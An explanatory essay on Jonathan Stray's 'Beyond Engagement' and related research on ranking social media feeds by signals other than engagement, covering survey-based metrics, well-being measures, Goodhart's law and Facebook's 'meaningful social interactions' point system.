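# Jonathan Stray's "Beyond Engagement": Aligning Recommender Systems with Prosocial Goals

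## What does "Beyond Engagement" argue?

*Beyond Engagement: Aligning Algorithmic Recommendations With Prosocial Goals* is a short article by Jonathan Stray about recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with roughly 100 member companies, universities, media organizations and civil society groups, published it on 21 January 2021. Most recommender systems rank items by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and views. Stray asks what else these systems could rank by.

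The article reports on a workshop the Partnership held in September 2020 for 40 researchers, platform product managers, policy experts, journalists and civil society representatives. Its recommendations are themes Stray drew from the presentations and discussions, so some of the ideas came from the participants.

### From ratings to engagement scores

Recommenders began by asking people what they liked. In the early 1990s, readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, faced more than 8,000 newsgroups and over 100 megabytes of new messages a day. In *GroupLens* (1994), Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues built them a filter. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, usually with a keystroke. The software predicted how much a reader would enjoy an unopened article by using the scores it got from people whose past scores tended to agree with that reader's.

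The trouble was that people did not rate much. Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997), in *GroupLens*, a follow-up with the same main title, reported a seven-week public trial in which 250 registered users submitted 47,569 ratings. In busy newsgroups users rated as few as 1 to 2 percent of the articles. Partly they were reading selectively, which is what a filter is for, but they also skipped the rating on articles they had read. Meanwhile the team had noticed that predictions from reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions from explicit scores. Other researchers had proposed rewarding people for rating. Konstan and colleagues wondered why anyone would bother, if software could collect the same information by watching. (Payment returns 24 years later as Stray's third recommendation.)

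Recommender systems came to rely more on observing what users did than on asking them for ratings. In *Google News Personalization*, Das, Datar and colleagues (2007) described a system that counted a click as a positive vote for a story. They conceded that clicks are noisier than star ratings and carry no information about dislike. They thought the noise was a minor problem on their site, where readers saw a clean summary before clicking. They worried instead that a summary might be so good that an interested reader would never click.

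Designers have since added comments, shares, watch time and many other signals, and they combine them all in a scoring formula. According to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the formula is mainly a weighted sum of probabilities, such as the probability that a user will click on an item, comment on it or share it. Employees usually choose the weights by hand, using experiments, user surveys and judgement.

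Here is an invented example. Suppose a platform uses

score = P(click) + 4 × P(comment)

and has two items to rank. An outrage headline has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.10 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. A local explainer, say on a change to the bus routes, has chances of 0.20 and 0.04 and scores 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. The headline goes on top. It also leads on both terms, so no positive weights for clicks and comments could put the explainer first. Only a term of some other kind could do that.

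Real weights can be more lopsided. Twitter left most of the key settings out of the code it published in 2023, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found some weights in an accompanying file. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, they counted a like as half a retweet and a reply that the original author answered as 75 retweets.

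The method is still in use. In January 2026, X, formerly Twitter, published new feed code built on the same architecture as the Grok language model. The code scores posts based on the user's past interactions, raising posts the user is likely to like and lowering those likely to lead to a block, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). Although the neural network is new, X's documentation still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

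### The argument

Stray starts with a good argument for engagement, which is that nobody uses a system that produces none. This holds for news, films and social posts, whether advertising, subscriptions or philanthropy funds the system. Engagement dominates even at the BBC, a public broadcaster.

This conflicts with the popular view that advertising is to blame. If Stray is right, a platform could switch to subscriptions and still have most of the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) reached a similar view from economic theory in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They argue that the problem is more fundamental than any one platform's incentives, because platforms infer what users want from what users do, and many users seem to regret the time they spend. However, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains that how a company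 makes money can affect whether it cares more about keeping people on the platform for longer or about getting them to click and interact.

But not everything engaging is good for us, and people have recognized this since the sensationalist "yellow journalism" of the 1890s. Stray mentions conspiracy theories, polarization and addictive behavior as widely discussed harms, and calls the question of whether and how platforms contribute to them complex. The reading list that participants put together includes evidence on both sides. In one study, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and measured slightly higher well-being and slightly lower polarization. In another, polarization in the US had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Stray's argument is compatible with both results because it needs only the weaker claim that what people click on sometimes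 differs from what is worth their time.

Stray blames the gap on operationalization, turning an abstract idea into something that can be measured repeatedly. Early news recommenders operationalized "valuable to user" as "user clicked on the headline". Clicks are a real sign of interest, but clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks." On this account, a platform could end up promoting clickbait even if nobody there wanted it and the code worked perfectly, because the designers had specified clicks as the measure of value.

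Some ideas are easy enough to define in terms an engineer can use. For "timeliness", a designer can treat posts from the last day or week as the most timely and older ones as progressively less so. "Credibility" and "diversity" are much harder to define. Stray's example comes from the News Quality Initiative, in which journalists and technologists try to define goals for news ranking. Its reviewers found that, in a local news feed for Des Moines, four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top-five stories. They called for more variety but did not say how many outlets would be enough, which an engineer would need to know.

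Stray wants better measures but admits they will be imperfect too. A measure changes its meaning once it becomes a target, which is Goodhart's law. Measures also fail when the world changes, as a number of machine learning models did during COVID. And a team that does no qualitative research on its users cannot know when it should measure something new. Stray still supports using metrics because recommender systems operate at such a large scale.

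"Beyond Engagement" argues for supplementing engagement with better measures. Stray writes, "Engagement isn't going away, but we need better measures to capture what it misses." Well-being metrics, which are survey or statistical measures of how people's lives are going, provide no "grand answer" according to Stray and will be too general for many systems. Two years later, in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) still granted that clicks and likes can hold useful information about what matters to people. Summaries often misread Stray's position as a call to drop engagement. A homework sheet for the university course *CSC2515*, for instance, attributes to Stray the suggestion of "shifting from engagement metrics to 'well-being metrics'". The title makes this mistake easy, as does one of the workshop's own topics, which was what the goal of recommenders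 should be if not engagement.

Stray proposes adding terms to the formula. In the invented example, suppose the platform also predicts the probability that a user would call an item worth their time, and adds twice that number to the score. If the probability is 0.10 for the outrage headline and 0.50 for the explainer, the scores become 0.90 and 1.36. The explainer now ranks higher, even though clicks and comments count as much as before.

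The article closes its argument with five recommendations:

1. Build better controls, so that users can adjust things like the mix of topics.
2. Develop standardized survey-based metrics, which would also let people compare one recommender with another.
3. Pay users for better data, for example by having them answer a question every day.
4. Recommend whole feeds instead of scoring items one at a time, so that ten stories about Donald Trump do not fill the top ten places.
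5. Encourage the creation of different feeds, such as one from the BBC or a doctor's feed for health information.

### Was ranking ever about engagement alone?

People who work at platforms have objected to the premise. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, an article for the law and policy site Lawfare, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) wrote that focusing on engagement alone misses the complexity of these systems. Recommenders also use recency, metadata and survey answers. Instagram will not recommend certain sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement they attract. Arcamona and colleagues say Instagram's goal is to create value for users, and they deny that it ranks posts to keep people on the platform for as long as possible.

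Three of the four authors work at Meta, which owns Instagram, and Meta gives Lawfare financial support. They disclose both facts. Funding is a poor way to settle the matter, since Facebook was also a funding member of the Partnership on AI, according to a notice above Stray's earlier post for the organization, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*.

Their own examples show that Instagram still uses engagement to rank content. They write that it "supplements engagement-based ranking with surveys" to fight clickbait. The important signals they list for Stories are all forms of engagement, namely viewing history, likes and direct messages. For Explore, where people discover new accounts, one of the more important signals is also engagement, measured by how many users like, comment on, share or save a post, and how quickly. Surveys have a larger role in Reels, the short-video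 section, where most of what people see comes from accounts they do not follow.

Some of the dispute is about what "engagement" means. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define it as user behaviors that occur in normal use of a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition includes likes but excludes survey answers and credibility scores for news sources. The 21 authors, who include people from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, write that most recommenders optimize some form of engagement "at their core" but also use many other signals.

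That seems about right, and it is compatible with what Stray wrote in 2021. The Lawfare article is correct that other signals exist, and Stray had already described Facebook's and YouTube's surveys. This counts against the claim that platforms rank only by engagement, but much less against the claim that engagement dominates. How heavily it dominates is hard to know from outside because companies rarely publish the weights they give each signal. A later working group, which brought Stray together with representatives of seven platforms, provides some indirect evidence. It found that non-engagement signals still had much unrealized potential, according to Hendrix's (2024) interview with Stray and Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. This suggests that platforms had not already moved on from engagement.

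### Narrow alignment

Stray had set out the underlying idea in that earlier post, from April 2020. AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to act according to human values, and most research on it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future system with broad abilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example that someone who sends a robot for coffee does not want it to get the coffee by any means necessary, such as killing people on the way. Stray saw a smaller version of this problem in existing systems and named it "narrow alignment". Designers gave the first generation of these systems obvious goals such as engagement and efficiency, which had bad side effects.

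Stray thought narrow alignment was much easier than general alignment because designers can learn from how existing systems behave, and because people run these systems and can change the objective when it goes wrong. The second reason seems stronger. Designers can observe what a feed shows people without knowing how it affects them, and Stray and colleagues listed this among the open problems in 2022. Even large observational studies, for example, struggle to tell whether social media causes depression or depressed people use social media more.

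Stray shares some of the unease readers may feel about managing human happiness by numbers, but points out that optimization on this scale is already happening and that leaving it alone is also a decision. The post doesn't settle who should choose the numbers. Stray argues that the people affected should have a say, but it is not obvious how a platform would ask a billion users.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, turned the idea into a research program. They define recommender alignment as the problem of making recommendations serve the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. Looking at how companies had repaired their recommenders in practice, they found the same three phases again and again, and clickbait shows how these work:

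- **Identification.** Designers notice that misleading headlines are drawing people in, and develop a definition of "clickbait".
- **Operationalization.** They devise a procedure for spotting it. Yahoo and Facebook at first used dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before coming back. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled, and this worked better than hand-made measures alone.
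- **Adjustment.** They change the system so that it shows less of it. They can add an objective when they train the model, favor product launches that bring clickbait down, or remove and demote individual items as the system builds the feed.

"Beyond Engagement" grants that this approach has worked but criticizes it as reactive. Companies take up problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and each round takes months if not years. A fix can also cause the next problem. For example, a platform that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent in the app gets less clickbait but perhaps more addiction. Worst, companies address the problems that designers and their social circles happen to see. Better measurement alone does not solve this, since a team can accurately measure the wrong thing.

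To get past this they take four directions from AI alignment research. One is useful definitions and measures of alignment, including standard tests for each domain. Another is participation: at a food donation service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped to build the matching algorithm, and its designers reported a fairer distribution. A third is interactive value learning, in which the system keeps learning from users what they want instead of relying on a fixed set of training data. The last is to design around considered judgments, for example by showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking how happy they are with it. (Two of the co-authors, Vendrov and Nixon, had suggested a monthly summary of this kind in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum.)

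In the paper, Stray and the co-authors want to look beyond surveys to new ways for users and recommenders to interact continuously. But two of the article's five recommendations rest on surveys, a safer approach because platforms were already running them and knew how to use the answers in a ranking formula. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, summarized both pieces for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people who work on AI alignment. Shah admitted to not following the field closely, but thought both pieces were meaningful progress and hoped to see more papers that put such solutions into practice.

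In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues widened the subject from engagement to human values. They started from values rather than harms because a news recommender that avoids false stories still needs some basis for choosing among the true ones. They then follow one hypothetical change, a more politically diverse news feed, through a large company in seven steps, and much of the work is organizational. The team must show that the change does not lower other metrics by more than a set amount. If engagement falls, the team has to negotiate with colleagues over whether the gain in diversity is worth it. Afterwards it needs guardrails to keep another team's launch from undoing the gain unnoticed. This partly explains why engagement is so hard to replace, even where nobody is especially attached to it.

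Several of the article's proposals reappear in the synthesis as open problems. Most controls still reach no more than a few percent of users, and nearly all the feedback recommenders receive is still behavioral. The authors' most promising remedy for that is to ask some users about their experience and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Companies were already doing this in 2022, but the authors knew of essentially no public research on it.

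## Can surveys and well-being measures steer a feed?

A click is an ambiguous signal because the platform records the same click from a reader who loves an article and one who closes it after ten seconds feeling cheated. In the interview with Hendrix, Stray's answer was to "just ask people".

### Predicting survey answers

Platforms can't ask every user about every post, so they ask a small sample of users a question such as "Was this worth your time?" about posts those users have just seen. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any post, and the platform adds this prediction to the ranking score alongside the predicted clicks and comments. Stray admitted to Hendrix that guessing the answer to a question nobody asked "sounds ridiculous", but platforms already use the same technology to guess what people will click on.

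In the invented example, clicks and comments gave the outrage headline 0.70 points and the local explainer 0.36. Now add a term w × P("worth your time"), where w is a weight the platform chooses, and suppose this time that the model predicts 0.30 for the headline and 0.60 for the explainer. The scores become

headline = 0.70 + 0.30w

explainer = 0.36 + 0.60w

The explainer ranks first when 0.30w is greater than 0.34, or when w is above about 1.13. The platform would only have to weight a "worth your time" answer slightly more than a click.

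Raising the survey term's weight, w, is a poor substitute for better data. Suppose readers feel the same as before about the two items, but the model has seen few survey answers. With so little data to distinguish the items, its best predictions are close to the average for both, so it might predict 0.43 for the headline and 0.47 for the other item. Now w has to exceed 8.5 for the other item to outrank the headline. If the platform sets w to 9, the survey term supplies nearly the whole score (3.87 of the headline's 4.57 points), and an error of 0.05 in one prediction moves a score by 0.45, which is more than the headline's original lead.

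The best public source on how well platforms' models predict survey answers is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of Stray's working group with the platforms. Its 18 participants came from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. They debated 20 propositions for eight hours, and the paper sets out the public evidence for each, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys, which ask a user about one particular item. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

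That is low, since the model accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in answers, but it may still be useful. If 45 percent of people say yes to a question, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 will typically make predictions about ten percentage points above or below that average. If it predicts 0.35 for the headline and 0.55 for the explainer, w needs to exceed only 1.7. However, several platforms told the workshop that the quality of the same model's predictions varied by user and by subject, such as cats and politics.

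### Paid panels and standard questions

More survey answers would help, but Stray sees three obstacles to getting them. People don't come to a platform to fill out surveys, and they stop responding if it asks too often (survey fatigue). Some groups are more likely to respond than others. Opt-in surveys also provide poor data on individuals over time, so a platform can't track how a person's opinion changes as the feed adjusts to them.

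Stray therefore proposed paying a panel of users, perhaps to answer one question a day. Payment gives people a reason to keep answering, and daily answers would show how each person's views change. Stray thought such data might be rich enough for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices lead to better survey answers later. Payment may not fix the problem of who responds, because people who sign up for paid surveys are also self-selected.

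The argument for standard questions is that wording affects answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answered significantly differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would anger others. Participants also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. If one platform reports that 80 percent of posts were worth people's time and another reports 60 percent, the gap may come from differences in wording, which standard questions would rule out.

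Cunningham and colleagues also give a less comfortable reason for it, perhaps unintentionally. Multiple platforms had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality metrics. They point out that a company can use this method to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention." Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

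Such choices can have good results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. But it is strange for a company to listen to users through a survey it selected because it already knew what the answers would support. Selecting surveys this way would be harder if platforms had to use a question that someone else had fixed in advance.

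### What people say they want

Surveys are worth this trouble only if people's answers differ from their clicks. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

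Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average, and researchers often call 0.2 a small effect.) But they rated the algorithm's choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So for politics at least, the algorithm was holding people's attention with tweets they said they did not want.

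Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the same question with 715 American users of X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by people's answers. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own selection, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

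Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side, so the one-sided filtering looks fixable. But this fix required a judgement about what is good for public debate, which the users' answers alone did not supply.

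The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A real platform might do better because it could look for civil posts from the other side in a much larger pool. But the simulation also used people's actual answers, while a platform has to predict them, and at a correlation of 0.2 much of the benefit would probably disappear.

The worry about paid panels also applies to these participants, who came from an online site for paid tasks. Fifty-three percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of the Twitter users in a national election survey.

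### A question about coming back

Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term user retention, but the participants knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since published some in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues. The paper describes a survey in the video feed of a large, unnamed social media platform. After a video, users rated how likely they were to come back to the platform for more of the same kind, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

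The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, and users could decline to answer. To correct for uneven response rates, the researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely responded. They asked other users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

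The new question, about returning, was easily the best of the three at predicting whether someone would come back the next day. A model using only behavior and background data was right 78 percent of the time. Adding answers to the new question raised that to 83 percent, while adding answers to "worth your time" left it at 78.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the answers and used it in the last stage of ranking. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a "likely" answer was above 0.76, got a penalty if it was below 0.38, and otherwise kept its old score. This is a sensible way to use a weak model, and it differs from adding the prediction to the score as a weighted term. In the invented example, a headline at 0.30 would drop, but predictions of 0.43 and 0.47 would change nothing, so the 0.04 difference between them would not affect the ranking.

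A 14-day test gave these results:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

(The paper calls these figures percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so percentages make more sense.)

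The gain in retention is tiny, about three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero. The fall in complaints is much clearer. This is encouraging for Stray's argument because a survey signal reduced content that people objected to without worsening anything the company measured.

It also weakens the case for paying people to answer surveys, at least at a company of Meta's size, because voluntary answers were enough to build a useful model. Those answers did not let Bakhshi and colleagues follow individuals over time, which they leave to future work.

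But the question measures whether people expect to return, not whether returning is good for them. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning and regrets it could truthfully answer "very likely". The paper acknowledges that its results do not establish effects on users' longer-run value. The new question compares well with "worth your time", which did not help to predict next-day return, but that result also suggests that "worth your time" picks up something retention misses. Stray wanted that kind of information, and a company that chooses its surveys by how well they predict retention will discard it.

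It is hard to tell how widely platforms use surveys in this way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, describes surveys as "far from pervasive" as ranking signals. Platforms often use them to learn about general sentiment rather than to optimize the feed, because surveys take effort, the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the workshop's figure of five out of seven, since the workshop brought together big companies with an interest in the subject, and a platform can use a survey without giving it much weight in the ranking.

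The institute points to some exceptions. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" to evaluate new models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went, which is about as close as a recommender gets to measuring whether a recommendation worked out in real life.

### Measuring whole lives

Well-being metrics are broader and don't refer to posts at all. A typical question is how satisfied someone is with life on a scale from 0 to 10. Governments adopted such measures because of dissatisfaction with GDP, which critics have called too narrow a goal since it was introduced in 1934. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, combines statistics with opinions in its Better Life Index. For example, it measures safety using both crime rates and surveys on whether people "feel safe walking alone at night." Stray values these metrics because they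 reflect a consensus that took decades to develop, so a recommender team doesn't have to invent its own definition of the good life.

The engineering association IEEE has collected hundreds of well-being measures in IEEE 7010, a standard for AI systems. The standard also recommends testing a product change by measuring users' well-being before and after it and comparing the difference with that among non-users. Suppose that users' average life satisfaction rises from 6.8 to 6.9 after a redesign, while non-users' rises from 6.8 to 7.0 over the same months. Users gained 0.1 less than non-users, so the redesign may have done harm even though users' satisfaction rose.

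Comparing users with non-users can mislead because non-users chose not to use the product and may differ from users in other ways. For instance, the start of a school year would affect the users of a platform full of teenagers more than it would affect non-users. A platform can make a fairer comparison by keeping a random set of users, called a holdout group, on the old version.

Well-being measures can evaluate a whole system but are little use for ranking single posts. A person who reports a well-being score of 7 this month may have seen thousands of posts, and that score also depends on their health, job and family. There is no good way to tell how much each post contributed, whereas the answer to "Was this worth your time?" is about one post.

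The effects are also very small. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If answers on the 0-to-10 scale typically lie two points from the average, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size by the usual statistical standard, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect one-fifth as large.

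Even studies with large samples have often found no effect on general well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions" and a six-month holdout group. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent, but general well-being did not change.

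Feeds may affect well-being in ways that experiments miss. A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills up with diet videos. Experiments on individual users also miss the effect of publishers changing what they produce to suit the algorithm, because that changes the feeds of both the treatment and control groups. Slow effects need long experiments, but according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most platforms do not run holdouts for longer than a business quarter.

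One workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works." Platforms have reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, which is much easier than making teenagers happier in general. Another recommended surveys about a whole session, as a middle ground between asking about single posts and asking about broad attitudes.

### The Facebook experiment

In 2023, Stray and Hadfield set out to steer a feed by something in this middle range. They had spent two years preparing an experiment on Facebook with Meta employees and researchers from six universities. The article announcing it, which WIRED also published as *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, explains the plan. For three months, paid volunteers would repeatedly answer questions about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends and getting useful advice. The researchers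 would model how the answers depended on the sources and topics in each person's feed. Then they would run the experiment again, using the model to choose content that should lead to better answers over time.

The experiment would have tested several of Stray's ideas together: a paid panel, questions adapted from an established scale of online social support, and a feed optimized for people's experience over months. Stray and Hadfield wanted to show that a platform could steer by any survey measure it chose, not to have Meta adopt their particular questions.

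The experiment was due to start later that year. No results or public explanation of whether it ran seem to have come out since. This is a little surprising, because the researchers had negotiated the right to disclose the reasons if anyone halted the project. But they had also warned that Meta's priorities could change quickly and that either party could still derail the work. For a later experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds from outside, according to the announcement of a seminar called *The Results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge with Jonathan Stray*.

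## What happens when a better measure becomes the target?

Goodhart's law applies to survey answers and well-being scores as much as to clicks. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes".

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which Stray cites, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several failures that the law covers. One occurs when the measure is an inexact match for the goal. Suppose a post's score is its true value to the reader plus random error, and the two vary equally. A post that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points more valuable than the average post. Ranking by score still beats ranking at random, but the top posts are, on average, worse than their scores suggest, and this is true of any inexact measure.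 The problem gets worse if the relationship between score and value changes at the extremes. For example, five comments under a photo are probably kind words from friends, but sixteen thousand are probably an argument.

A measure can also fail because people change their behavior to score well on it. The British in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A publisher who learns that comments lift a post can do much the same with arguments. In this case the measure may have been perfectly accurate on the day the platform adopted it. (Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the person using the measure breaks it directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.)

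Either failure can be mild or serious. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that which one occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are fairly common. Feeds are vulnerable to this harm because they choose a few posts out of thousands from the very top of the ranking, where posts with wildly inflated scores end up.

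### Facebook's theory of a good feed

Facebook adopted a new measure for its News Feed in 2018, for respectable reasons. In December 2017, two of its researchers reviewed the evidence on whether social media is bad for people and concluded that it depends on how people use it (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017, *Hard Questions*). In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In another study, people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, and the benefits were larger with close friends, but broadcasting status updates to everyone was not enough.

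A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed the goal of the product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Posts that started conversations would rank higher, according to Facebook's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). The company expected some people to game the new ranking and promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had a panel of thousands of users report which content they found most meaningful and designed its systems to match this "ground truth".

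In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) used such statements to reconstruct how the change worked. Research had linked active use to well-being, so Facebook used MSI as a proxy for well-being. It made MSI a goal for the News Feed team and trained a model to predict which posts would produce it. Stray approved of the clear link to earlier research but found no published results and no record that users had any say in the choice. Facebook had disclosed only that related changes to its video recommendations cut time spent by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. Stray also objected that the measure considered people only as individuals, because a community's well-being is more than the sum of its members' well-being.

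### What the points rewarded

Much of the missing information came out in September 2021, eight months after "Beyond Engagement". In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents describing a point system for MSI. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. According to Metz's CNN report on the same leak, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a comment was significant if it had at least five or so different words, which an insult can have as easily as a condolence.

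In an invented example, a baby photo gets 200 likes and 5 significant comments, while a post attacking a politician gets 40 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 significant comments.

baby photo = 200 + (5 × 30) = 350

attack = 40 + (40 × 5) + (30 × 30) = 1,140

Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If friends count in full and only strangers react to the attack, its score falls to 342, just behind the baby photo. One more significant comment from a stranger adds 9 points and puts the attack back in front.

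The company used these points to measure how well the change was working. They may not have been the weights in the ranking formula, but the formula seems to have had the same bias. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the Washington Post that engineers had programmed the ranking algorithm to give extra value to emoji reactions, including "angry". According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary, Facebook reasoned that a reaction took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger impression. That is plausible, but a strong impression can also be negative.

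In the documents, MSI is a weighted count of engagement. Stray had understood it as a count of interactions that people reported as meaningful. Facebook chose the weights in a little over a month, based partly on surveys that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with no added text still got as many points as five likes. The weights also partly reflected what keeps people posting, because Facebook used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post.

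This fits a motive that Facebook had said less about. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using the platform. The company could sincerely want both healthier users and more comments, but the two goals require different measures, and MSI was a poor measure of well-being even before anyone tried to game it. The research that Ginsberg and Burke cited was about personal exchanges, especially with close friends, and offers little evidence about comments under a news story. Their post also mentions a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

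### What happened to the feed

The gaming followed within months. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." That November a Facebook researcher checked and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

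Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, and nobody could observe what would have happened in Poland without MSI. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Still, parties in several countries complained, as did a publisher with different interests, and they all described the incentive that the points would create. MSI therefore probably made some political content worse, but the complaints don't show by how much.

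The change had almost no effect on ordinary users. The survey of 100,000 people that tested it found no difference in general well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook did find a 0.5 percent rise in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. If 200 people in every 1,000 had given that answer before, 201 would give it afterwards. Other surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, Goodhart's law looks weak for well-being and strong for politics, where the pursuit of MSI seems to have done harm. Comparison with a holdout group could not have revealed any political harm caused by changes in what parties post, because it misses those changes.

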